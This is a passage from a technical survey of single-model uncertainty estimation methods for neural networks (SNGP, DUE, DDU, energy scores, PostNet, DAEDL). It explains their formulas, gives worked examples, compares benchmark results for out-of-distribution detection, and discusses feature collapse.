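DUQ is harder to train on CIFAR-100's hundred categories, though reports differ on how hard. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, lists a DUQ model with 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 79.8% for an ordinary network, so DUQ can converge there. In an extended version of that paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe DUQ's radial basis layer as difficult to optimise and to scale to that many classes. In their CIFAR experiments, they replaced it with SNGP's output layer and kept only DUQ's gradient penalty. They left DUQ out of their ImageNet comparison because methods of this kind constrained the network too much and lowered its accuracy.

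The size of the matrices W_c is another obstacle. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each class had a 512 by 512 matrix, or 262,144 weights, whereas an ordinary final layer needs 512 weights and a bias per class. At that size, the final layer would need about 26 million weights for a hundred classes and about 262 million for ImageNet's thousand.

### SNGP's case for uniform predictions

SNGP, or spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, keeps the softmax and makes the predicted probabilities more even far from the data. Liu and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose that nothing is known about the correct label of an input outside the training domain. If a network gives each of K classes probability 1/K, its log loss is ln K whatever the label turns out to be. Any other prediction gives at least one class less than 1/K, and the loss is higher if that class is correct. The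 uniform prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case loss. Combining the two domains gives

p(y|x) = p_in(y|x) · P(in) + (1/K) · P(out)

where p_in is the prediction learned from the training data, and P(in) and P(out) are the probabilities that the input is inside or outside the training domain.

The argument is based on the worst case for unfamiliar inputs, but real ones are often easier. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to recognize trucks, so for a pickup truck, "truck" is a more sensible prediction than a uniform spread over animals and vehicles. Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this exception. The argument also shows only that a predictor should take P(in) into account. Estimating P(in) from distance requires a distance that matches meaningful differences between inputs, which the theory assumes but does not provide.

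### The Gaussian-process output layer

In SNGP, spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which is meant to keep distances in feature space informative. The new output layer then turns those distances into uncertainty about the logits.

The output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before training, each logit has mean 0 and variance 1 at every point z in feature space. The values of a logit at two points z and z′ have covariance k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), so they are similar when the points are close. Observing a logit at one point therefore reduces its variance nearby. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. As r grows, the mean of each logit returns to 0, which makes all classes equally probable.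 The score that Keller and colleagues used for their robot arm has the same form as this variance.

An exact Gaussian process with N training examples requires inverting an N by N matrix. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries. SNGP avoids this inversion with two standard approximations.

The first approximation, random Fourier features, replaces the kernel with a fixed list of D random cosine functions, usually 1,024 of them:

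φ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(Wz + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product φ(z)·φ(z′) is close to k(z, z′) because the average of 2 cos(w·z + b) cos(w·z′ + b) over random w and b is exactly exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2). Each logit is φ(z)·β, where β is a vector of D trainable weights, and the network trains by ordinary gradient descent.

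The second, the Laplace approximation, estimates how uncertain β remains after training. It fits a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the loss there. With two classes, the inverse covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples and p_i is the predicted probability for example i. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute it. The variance of the logit at a new input is φᵀΣφ, which is small if many training examples had similar values of φ.

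The variance doesn't depend on distance alone, because each training example's contribution is weighted by the factor p_i(1 − p_i). This factor is 0.25 for an example with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99, so an ambiguous training example reduces the variance around it about 25 times as strongly as a confidently classified one.

### From variance to confidence

The last step turns the mean and variance into class probabilities. In 2020, Liu and colleagues drew ten random sets of logits from the Gaussian and averaged their softmax outputs. This is fast because it repeats only the last step, not the whole network. The 2022 version uses a closed formula, which performed about as well:

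p = softmax(logit / √(1 + λ·variance)), with λ = π/8

Take two classes and a logit of 3 in favour of the first:

| Variance | Logit after division | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 0.851 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.733 |

The predicted class never changes, since the formula divides every logit by the same number. A variance of 20 is impossible with the kernel as defined above, where the variance can't exceed 1. SNGP has another setting, the kernel amplitude, which scales all the variances. In 2022, Liu and colleagues fitted it by minimising the log loss on held-out familiar data. How much confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on an amplitude fitted without using any such inputs. The amplitude doesn't affect how inputs rank by variance.

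A large variance doesn't always produce a cautious prediction. If the logit were 10 instead of 3, confidence at variance 20 would still be 0.97. SNGP also relies on the logit shrinking far from the data, as the mean of an exact Gaussian process does. The random-feature version only approximates this. In a one-dimensional test, its mean stayed near zero away from the data but had periodic ripples, because cosines don't decay.

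### SNGP against ensembles

Both SNGP papers compare one SNGP model with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks, all Wide-ResNets. The 2020 paper measures OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), and the 2022 paper uses AUROC. Both metrics are 1 for perfect separation, but AUPR also depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test. The table therefore shows which method did better in each paper, but not whether either method improved between them.

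| Training set vs OOD set | SNGP, 2020 (AUPR) | Ensemble, 2020 (AUPR) | SNGP, 2022 (AUROC) | Ensemble, 2022 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.990 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.923 | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

SNGP won all four comparisons in 2020. In 2022 it won only against house numbers, and the ensemble won both near-OOD tests.

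One difference between the papers is the score. In 2020, Liu and colleagues scored every method by K / (K + Σ exp(logit)), which depends on how large the logits are. In 2022 they used the largest softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (5, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 0) give identical softmax probabilities, but the 2020 score is 0.02 for the first and 0.12 for the second. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss. The 2020 score therefore suits ordinary networks less well than SNGP, whose logits should shrink with distance, and Liu and colleagues say they chose it because it works better for distance-aware models. When they tried the 2020 score again in 2022, SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN rose from 0.960 to 0.984, a bigger gain than SNGP's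 lead over the ensemble on that pair.

The 2022 results also raise doubts about the value of spectral normalisation. With the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation, the network scored 0.964 on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN and 0.902 on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, compared with 0.960 and 0.902 for full SNGP. Nearly all the benefit on those pairs came from the Gaussian-process layer. In the 2020 paper, spectral normalisation had added 0.014 and 0.018 on the same pairs.

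SNGP also worked on text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 services, and tested whether it could recognise requests that belonged to none of them. SNGP's AUROC on this test was 0.969, against 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.897 for a single ordinary model. The ensemble classified in-scope requests more accurately (97.5% against 96.6%), but it took 84 milliseconds per sentence, against 17 for SNGP.

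The ensemble was also more accurate on images. In 2022 it beat SNGP by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet. The two were closer on calibration, which Liu and colleagues measured by expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On the ordinary test images, the ensemble had the lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 (0.011 against 0.017), and SNGP had the lower on CIFAR-100 (0.030 against 0.041) and ImageNet (0.013 against 0.017).

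The two approaches can be combined. An ensemble of ten SNGP models reached 0.967 on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN and 0.920 on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, better than either a single SNGP model or the ordinary ensemble. It takes as much computation as any other ensemble of ten.

### A distance or a changed probability

DUQ gives the user a distance-based score alongside its prediction, and the user has to decide how to use it. A kernel value of 0.135 doesn't mean the prediction has a 13.5% chance of being right. SNGP changes the probabilities themselves, so its uncertainty affects any decision that already uses them. If a company sends an image to a human reviewer whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, then in the worked example it would accept the prediction at variance 0, where confidence is 0.953, and send the image to the reviewer at variance 20, where confidence is 0.733. The company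 wouldn't need a separate threshold for unfamiliar images.

The changed probability again mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. A familiar but ambiguous input with variance 0 and a logit of 1.01 also gets a confidence of 0.733. But unlike DUQ, SNGP computes the variance separately, so a user can read it directly. On two-dimensional toy data, Liu and colleagues found that the variance followed distance from the data more closely than the final probability did, because the probability still depended strongly on the class boundary.

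### DUE: inducing points in place of random features

SNGP's random features can make its variance unreliable when the training set is large. They reduce the Gaussian process to a linear model with a fixed number of weights, and enough data can determine all of them. The variance then approaches zero everywhere, even where there are no data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 points, but with a million points from the same distribution it was as certain there as it was among the data.

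Their alternative, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), keeps spectral normalisation but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points, a small set of artificial points in feature space that stand in for the full training set. DUE initialises these points by clustering the features of some training images, then trains their positions together with the network's weights. Because the kernel is unchanged, the variance still rises away from the data however large the training set is, and DUE gave similar uncertainty in the gap at both training-set sizes. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only about 3% longer than for a softmax network.

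At distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. The gap between DUE and the ensemble could be chance, since both had a standard error of 0.005 over five runs. DUE's accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 96.6% for the ensemble.

DUE also handles regression, where the output is a number and DUQ's yes-or-no loss doesn't apply. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on predicting how much individual infants benefit from a treatment, using about 750 records and referring 10% of the cases to an expert. Referring the most uncertain cases instead of random ones cut DUE's error on the rest from 0.91 to 0.48, or 47%. For an ensemble of five networks, it cut the error from 1.14 to 0.76, or 33%. On a harder version of the data, with half the cases referred, the reductions were 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble.

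## How is the density of training features estimated?

A density score fits a probability distribution to the features of the training images, then evaluates that distribution at the features of a new input. Low density indicates an unfamiliar input, as large distance did in the earlier methods. Distance and density usually agree, but they can rank inputs differently when some classes are more spread out than others. For a class c with Gaussian features, the log density at z is

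ln N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) = −½ · (squared Mahalanobis distance) − ½ ln |Σ_c| − constant

The determinant |Σ_c| is larger when class c's features spread over a larger volume. It affects the ranking only when each class has its own covariance. Lee and colleagues share one covariance across classes, so every class has the same determinant.

In an example with one feature and two equally common classes, class A follows N(0, 1) and class B follows N(10, 25), where the second number is the variance. B's standard deviation is therefore five times A's.

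| z | Distance to the nearer class, in that class's standard deviations | Density over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.019 |

The point z = 10 is B's mean, so its distance is zero. But the density at z = 1 is about 3.2 times the density at z = 10, because B has the same number of examples spread over a wider range. With 1,000 training examples per class, about 52 would lie within 0.1 of z = 1 and about 16 within 0.1 of z = 10. Density is therefore better than distance for estimating how many similar examples the network has learned from, but worse for judging whether an input is typical of its class.

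### Densities at different depths

A network computes features at every layer, and any of them could supply the density. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, compared several layers of networks trained in the ordinary way. For classifiers, their method has four steps:

1. Record the chosen layer's output for every training image, together with the class that the network predicts. If the output has too many dimensions, reduce it to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
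2. For each predicted class y, fit a mixture of five Gaussians, p(z|y). Five components can follow shapes that a single Gaussian cannot.
3. Count how often the network predicts each class, to get p(y).
4. For a new input, use −ln Σ p(z|y)p(y) as the epistemic uncertainty. Apply Bayes' rule to get p(y|z), and use its entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty.

Postels and colleagues argue that no layer can recover information that an earlier layer discarded. Shallow layers should therefore respond to any change in the image, and deep layers mainly to changes that matter for the classification. They state this as a theorem that entropy never rises from one layer to the next. The theorem holds for discrete variables but not for continuous features, since doubling every feature raises the entropy by ln 2 per dimension. The intuition about lost information does not depend on the theorem.

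The table below gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 and, for comparison, for the mutual information of ten networks. The deepest layer in the table is the logits, which have only ten dimensions.

| Training set | OOD images | First layer | Middle layer | Logits | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
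| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

No layer did best on every test. The first layer beat the ensemble at telling photographs from house numbers, but it barely detected rotation, which leaves most edges and colours intact. In the last row, it ranked about 96% of pairs the wrong way, giving the house number the higher density (AUROC 0.042). Reversing the score would correct that row but spoil the white noise result, and a user couldn't know in advance which direction to use.

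Postels and colleagues also changed familiar images gradually, rotating digits in steps of 20° and adding increasing noise to house numbers. Density in the shallow layers responded quickly to slight changes, while density in the deep layers responded more slowly and followed the ensemble more closely. They recommend the deep layers for epistemic uncertainty, arguing that the score should rise when the network starts to generalise badly, and that an input can be new without causing errors.

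A further test added a training loss for reconstructing the image from the features, which makes the features keep more information. This improved OOD detection and left accuracy on increasingly distorted images unchanged. But it also changed the density scores on the mildly distorted images considerably, and there was no way to tell from the data which scores were right. Tuning a density for OOD detection can therefore change its behaviour near the training data in ways that the OOD benchmark doesn't measure.

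Mukhoti and colleagues cite the score of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN as evidence that density in an unconstrained network falls well short of modern methods. The same table weakens that criticism, because its ensemble of ten reached only 0.72, whereas the DDU paper's ensemble of five scored 0.972 on the same pair using mutual information. Differences in the networks or their training must explain much of that gap.

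The approach extends to regression, where there are no classes to fit separately. Postels and colleagues used a normalising flow, a chain g of invertible transformations that turns the features into a simple distribution p₀, such as a standard Gaussian. The density of the features is then p₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|, where the determinant corrects for stretching so that the total probability stays at 1. They conditioned the flow on the network's predicted value. On a one-dimensional curve with a gap in its 750 training points, the density fell in the gap, as it should, and the resulting uncertainty resembled that of an ensemble and a Gaussian process.

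### Why many dimensions make density misleading

The reversed result for house numbers fits a general property of high-dimensional distributions. In a standard Gaussian with 512 dimensions, the squared distance from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so practically every sample lies in a thin shell far from the mean. The log density at the mean is 256 higher than at a typical sample. An input whose features are all close to average would look unlike any training image and still get a higher density than all of them.

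Images of house numbers tend to be smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their low-level features may well fall towards the centre. Postels and colleagues connect their result to a known failure of generative models, which can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness, because it also treats the class mean as the most familiar point.

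Reducing the number of dimensions eases the problem but discards directions in which unfamiliar inputs might differ from the training data. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) estimates uncertainty without fitting a density. It keeps a trained network's weights fixed and replaces the activation function at a chosen layer with a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function. The uncertainty grows as the layer's inputs move away from those seen in training.

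### The energy score

The cheapest density-like score requires no fitting at all. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a different group from the one behind SNGP, proposed the log-sum-exp of the logits f_c(x):

score(x) = ln Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

In their terms the energy is minus this score, so familiar inputs should have low energy. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the score is close to that logit. The softmax discards this information:

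| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 10.0001 |
| (2, −8, −8) | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 2.0001 |

SNGP's 2020 score depends on the same sum and ranks inputs in the same order. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

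This is a density only if exp(f_c(x)) is taken to be proportional to the joint probability density of image x and class c. Summing over the classes then gives p(x) = Σ exp(f_c(x)) / Z, where Z is the total over all possible images. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that leaving out Z doesn't affect the ranking, because Z is the same for every image.

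If Z is finite, the score is therefore the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, but not necessarily the density of the training images. Cross-entropy doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so a network could add 8 to every logit for one image without changing the loss. This would multiply the image's supposed density by e⁸, or about 3,000. Training never computes Z, so giving some images more density doesn't require giving others less.

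Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of training images. The gradients partly support them. If p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y is the correct class, a small gradient step on the logits changes the score in proportion to

p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{c≠y} p_c²

This is positive whenever the correct class has more than half the probability. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, it is 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16. Training therefore tends to raise the score on images the network classifies correctly. But the same weights also process unfamiliar images, and no term in the loss lowers the score for those.

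Gradient descent also makes pairs like the one in the table unlikely. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the final layer's weights across classes. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The logits of every image then sum to roughly zero, whereas those in the table sum to 10 and −14. When the logits sum to exactly zero, the energy score equals the average of −ln p_c over the classes. It then depends only on the softmax probabilities but, unlike the largest probability, also reflects how small the smallest ones are.

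The energy score's gains over the softmax were uneven. Liu and colleagues tested both on a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the energy score also accepted 33% of OOD images, compared with 51% for the largest softmax probability. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and fell on SVHN house numbers (0.919 to 0.910) and textures (0.885 to 0.852). Mahalanobis distance, which had settings to tune, averaged 0.933. Mukhoti and colleagues found that energy scored only about 0.001 higher than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN.

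A second version works much better but does not measure density alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network to give low energy to CIFAR-10 images and high energy to a large collection of other images from the web. Only 3% of OOD images then passed as familiar, and AUROC rose to 0.989. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to separate the two collections would. The fine-tuned score therefore depends on which outliers the developer collects, as well as on the density of the familiar images.

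### DDU: one Gaussian per class

DDU fits an explicit density, and it does so as simply as possible. Mukhoti and colleagues set out the following procedure:

1. Train a softmax classifier with cross-entropy, using residual connections and spectral normalisation to keep unfamiliar inputs from landing on familiar features.
2. Pass the training set through the finished network once. For each class, compute the mean μ_c of the features, their covariance Σ_c, and the class's share π_c of the training set.
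3. For a new input with features z, compute q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c). A low ln q(z) means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high enough, use the softmax entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is too low, treat the input as unfamiliar and trust neither the prediction nor its entropy.

The second step is Gaussian discriminant analysis with a separate covariance for each class. It has a closed-form solution and needs no iterative fitting or OOD images. Because the softmax and the density are separate, a user can recalibrate the softmax by dividing its logits by a constant without changing the log density ln q(z).

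For the threshold in the fourth step, Mukhoti and colleagues suggest a density that 99% of the training images exceed. This threshold would probably reject more than 1% of new images from the training distribution, because the means and covariances were computed from the same training images. Held-out images would give a less biased threshold.

Together, the two scores can distinguish ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images, which DUQ could not do. An ambiguous digit has high density and high softmax entropy, whereas a picture of a shoe should have low density whatever its entropy. The separation isn't perfect, because ambiguous digits are often less typical of their class than clear ones, so their density tends to be somewhat lower.

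Separate covariances for each class also need far more data than a shared one. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the Wide-ResNet in the DDU experiments produces 640 features. The features of 500 images can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 141 directions and the Gaussian density is undefined. Adding a small constant ε to every variance makes the density defined. But a deviation of δ in one of the zero-variance directions then lowers the log density by δ²/(2ε), so the effect of such deviations depends largely on the choice of ε. Lee and colleagues' shared covariance avoids most of this problem by pooling all 50,000 images.

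### Why DDU keeps the softmax

Once DDU has a Gaussian for each class, it could classify with them too. Bayes' rule gives q(y|z) = π_y N(z; μ_y, Σ_y) / q(z), and the entropy of these probabilities could replace the softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues do this with their mixtures. Mukhoti and colleagues object that one mixture generally can't be best at both jobs, a problem they call objective mismatch. The log-likelihood of a labelled example splits in two:

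ln q(y, z) = ln q(y|z) + ln q(z)

A good classifier maximises the first term on the right, averaged over the data, and a good density estimator maximises the second. Gaussian discriminant analysis maximises their sum, where the slopes of the two terms cancel. Unless both slopes are zero, some small change to the Gaussians improves one term and worsens the other.

The goals can differ greatly when labels are noisy. Suppose half the training examples have a feature drawn from N(0, 1) and half from N(10, 1). In the first cluster, 96% of the labels are A and 4% are B, and in the second the shares are reversed. The table compares three ways to model these data with one Gaussian per class.

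| Model | Density at z = 0 | Density at z = 5, in the gap | Probability of B at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.199 | 0.0000015 | 0.04 |
| One Gaussian on each cluster, N(0, 1) and N(10, 1) | 0.199 | 0.0000015 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Gaussian discriminant analysis, N(0.4, 4.84) and N(9.6, 4.84) | 0.089 | 0.020 | 0.00007 |
| Gaussians widened to match the labels, N(0, 15.7) and N(10, 15.7) | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.04 |

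The first model has exactly the right density, but its label probabilities are far too close to 0 or 1. The last model gives the right probability for B at z = 0, but its density hardly falls in the gap, where there are almost no data. Gaussian discriminant analysis gets both the density and the label probabilities wrong, because the mislabelled examples pull each class mean towards the other cluster and inflate the variance.

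DDU therefore takes class probabilities from the softmax and uses the mixture only for density. This corrects the last column, but the density estimate still comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis and, in this example, is over 10,000 times too high in the gap. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture free to ignore the labels would estimate density better. They prefer the simpler fit because it takes a single pass and works well enough in their tests. When the classes form separate Gaussian clusters and the labels are clean, all the goals have the same solution. Curated benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 come closer to these conditions than noisy real-world data do.

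### PostNet: densities as counts

DDU leaves the user with two numbers and a threshold. Other methods feed the density into the prediction itself, as SNGP does with distance. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, treat density as a count of similar training examples. Their method, PostNet, maps each input to a vector z with few dimensions and fits a normalising flow p(z|c) for each class. With N_c training examples in class c, it computes

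α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z|c)

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The product N_c · p(z|c) acts as a pseudo-count of examples of class c seen near z, and the 1 represents a starting assumption that all classes are equally likely. The predicted probability of class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α values. With three classes:

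| Input | Pseudo-counts | Predicted probabilities | Sum of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class A | 100, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 103 |
| Ambiguous between A and B | 50, 50, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 103 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |

The sum of α indicates epistemic uncertainty and distinguishes the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one. Normalisation matters here, unlike with the energy score. Each p(z|c) must integrate to 1, so each class has a fixed total of N_c pseudo-counts, and placing more of them near the training data leaves fewer elsewhere.

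The pseudo-counts depend on the scale of the feature space, so they aren't literal counts. Shrinking every coordinate of a six-dimensional space by a factor of ten would multiply all the densities by a million. Charpentier and colleagues limit this rescaling by adding batch normalisation, which gives each coordinate roughly unit variance. They report that it also makes training more stable.

PostNet trains the network and the flows together. Charpentier and colleagues tested which parts mattered on *Sensorless Drive*, a table of measurements from electric motors, by leaving two of its eleven classes out of training and using them as OOD data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve:

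| Version | OOD detection | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Full PostNet | 0.887 | 98.0% |
| Flows fitted after training, with batch normalisation | 0.718 | 98.4% |
| Flows fitted after training, without it | 0.567 | 15.1% |
| No flows | 0.312 | 55.4% |
| Ensemble | 0.506 | 99.4% |

The full version detected the missing classes far better than the ensemble did, on data that the ensemble classified almost perfectly. Fitting the density after training, as DDU does, lowered detection performance by 0.17, although these networks lacked DDU's constraints on the features.

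Flows generally did better than mixtures of Gaussians in these experiments, whereas Postels and colleagues found mixtures sufficient for image classifiers. The choice of network also mattered, with PostNet's epistemic score on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN ranging from 0.58 with a small convolutional network to 0.78 with VGG-16. Charpentier and colleagues also found that performance dropped when z had too many dimensions. Using fewer dimensions makes the density easier to fit, but the network then has to encode everything that might mark an input as unfamiliar in a few numbers.

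### DAEDL: density as a temperature

*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) combines a Dirichlet output with DDU's density. It builds on evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the Dirichlet's α values directly, without using a density. On two crescents like those in the DUQ paper, such a network stayed confident far from the data, as the ensemble did in that paper.

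Their method, DAEDL, trains the network with spectral normalisation and α_c = exp(f_c(x)), which makes the predicted probabilities identical to a softmax. It then fits one Gaussian per class, as DDU does. At prediction time it rescales the log density to a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to the lowest log density among the training images and 1 to the highest, and computes

α_c = exp(s · f_c(x))

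Multiplying the logits by s is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/s, so low density flattens the prediction. For logits of (5, 0, 0), the top class has a probability of 0.99 at s = 1, 0.86 at s = 0.5 and 0.33 at s = 0. On the crescents, DAEDL's uncertainty increased with distance from the data in every direction.

The rescaling depends on the training images with the lowest and highest densities. Suppose the training images' log densities range from −400 to −200. An unfamiliar input at −1,000 gets s = 0 and a uniform prediction. If the training set also contains one corrupted image at −2,000, the same input gets s = 0.56, and with logits of (5, 0, 0) its confidence is 0.89.

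## Why can an unfamiliar input land among familiar features?

A distance or density score can only use differences that are still present in the features. If a network gives a new input the same features as a training image, Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, Gaussian density and SNGP's variance are the same for both. This is called feature collapse. A better density estimate doesn't help, because the network has already removed the difference between the two inputs.

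### How training discards information

Suppose each input has two coordinates, the label depends only on x₁, and x₂ is close to 0 in all the training data. A simple network computes the feature f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it barely changes w₂, while weight decay shrinks w₂ towards zero. If training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the feature is just x₁. The input (1, 50) then has the same feature as (1, 0), even though its second coordinate is far outside the training range.

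Collapse can also occur in directions that do vary in the training data. If x₂ is background brightness and is unrelated to the label, any dependence on x₂ adds noise to the predictions, so training lowers the loss by removing that dependence. Classifiers can discard relevant information too. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a network may rely on accidental correlations in the training data. If every boat in the training set is on blue water, a network can recognise boats by the water and ignore the hull.

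The network can ignore x₂ and still classify (1, 50) correctly if that input has the same label as (1, 0). But the training data don't show whether the label changes when x₂ is large, and an epistemic uncertainty score is supposed to reflect that gap in knowledge.

### Collapse in deep kernel learning

In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues studied collapse in deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on a network's features and trains the two together. Their simplest example had two clusters of points in the plane, one per class. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed on top of one of the classes. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, both explained below, kept that point away from the training data.

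They traced the collapse to the training objective, which has a data-fit term and a complexity penalty. With N training points, the data-fit term settles at about −N/2 once training converges. Further improvement must then come from reducing the penalty, which depends on the log determinant log |K + σ²I|. K holds the kernel similarities between the training features, and σ² is the noise variance.

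With two training points whose similarity is k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². Using the kernel exp(−d²/2) and σ² = 0.1, the penalty changes with the distance d between the two features as follows:

| Distance between features | Similarity k | Log determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.56 |

The penalty is smallest when the training points' features coincide, so training pulls those features together. The penalty involves only training points, but if the network brings their features together by flattening a direction, it also flattens that direction for every other input. This derivation assumes a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly explain collapse in softmax classifiers, which have no such penalty.

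When separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, SV-DKL, an existing deep kernel method, had an AUROC of 0.498 with unconstrained features, no better than chance, and 0.959 with constrained ones. GPDNN, the method that DUE builds on, rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained versions used VGG-19 and the constrained ones a Wide-ResNet, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. The unconstrained SV-DKL still classified 93.6% of the test images correctly, so its failure to separate the two datasets could not be detected from its accuracy.

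### The Dirty-MNIST test

Mukhoti and colleagues tested for collapse on Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. They made each ambiguous digit by blending a generative network's internal codes for two MNIST digits and decoding the result. They drew its labels from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers, so one image could appear with both the label 4 and the label 9. The training set had 60,000 ordinary images and 60,000 ambiguous ones.

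If a network maps a Fashion-MNIST clothing image to exactly the same features as a digit, the two images must also have the same feature density. So if the densities of the clothing images and the digits don't overlap, the network hasn't collapsed any of the tested clothing images onto the tested digits.

The densities overlapped heavily for LeNet and VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues report no overlap for the ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, though its AUROC of 0.9991 means about one in 1,100 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs was still ranked in the wrong order. The three networks had nearly equal calibration errors, between 2.1% and 2.3%, so calibration didn't reveal the difference in their features.

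Overlap in density is weaker evidence of collapse than separation is evidence against it. Two inputs can have equal density while lying on opposite sides of a class mean, and a poorly fitted Gaussian can give high density to a region with no training data. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that overlap need not mean collapse, so the results for LeNet and VGG-16 are consistent with collapse but don't prove it. The test also had no ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so the architecture varied along with the constraint.

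### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

To prevent collapse, DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU all try to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. The formal condition is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires, for every pair of inputs x and y,

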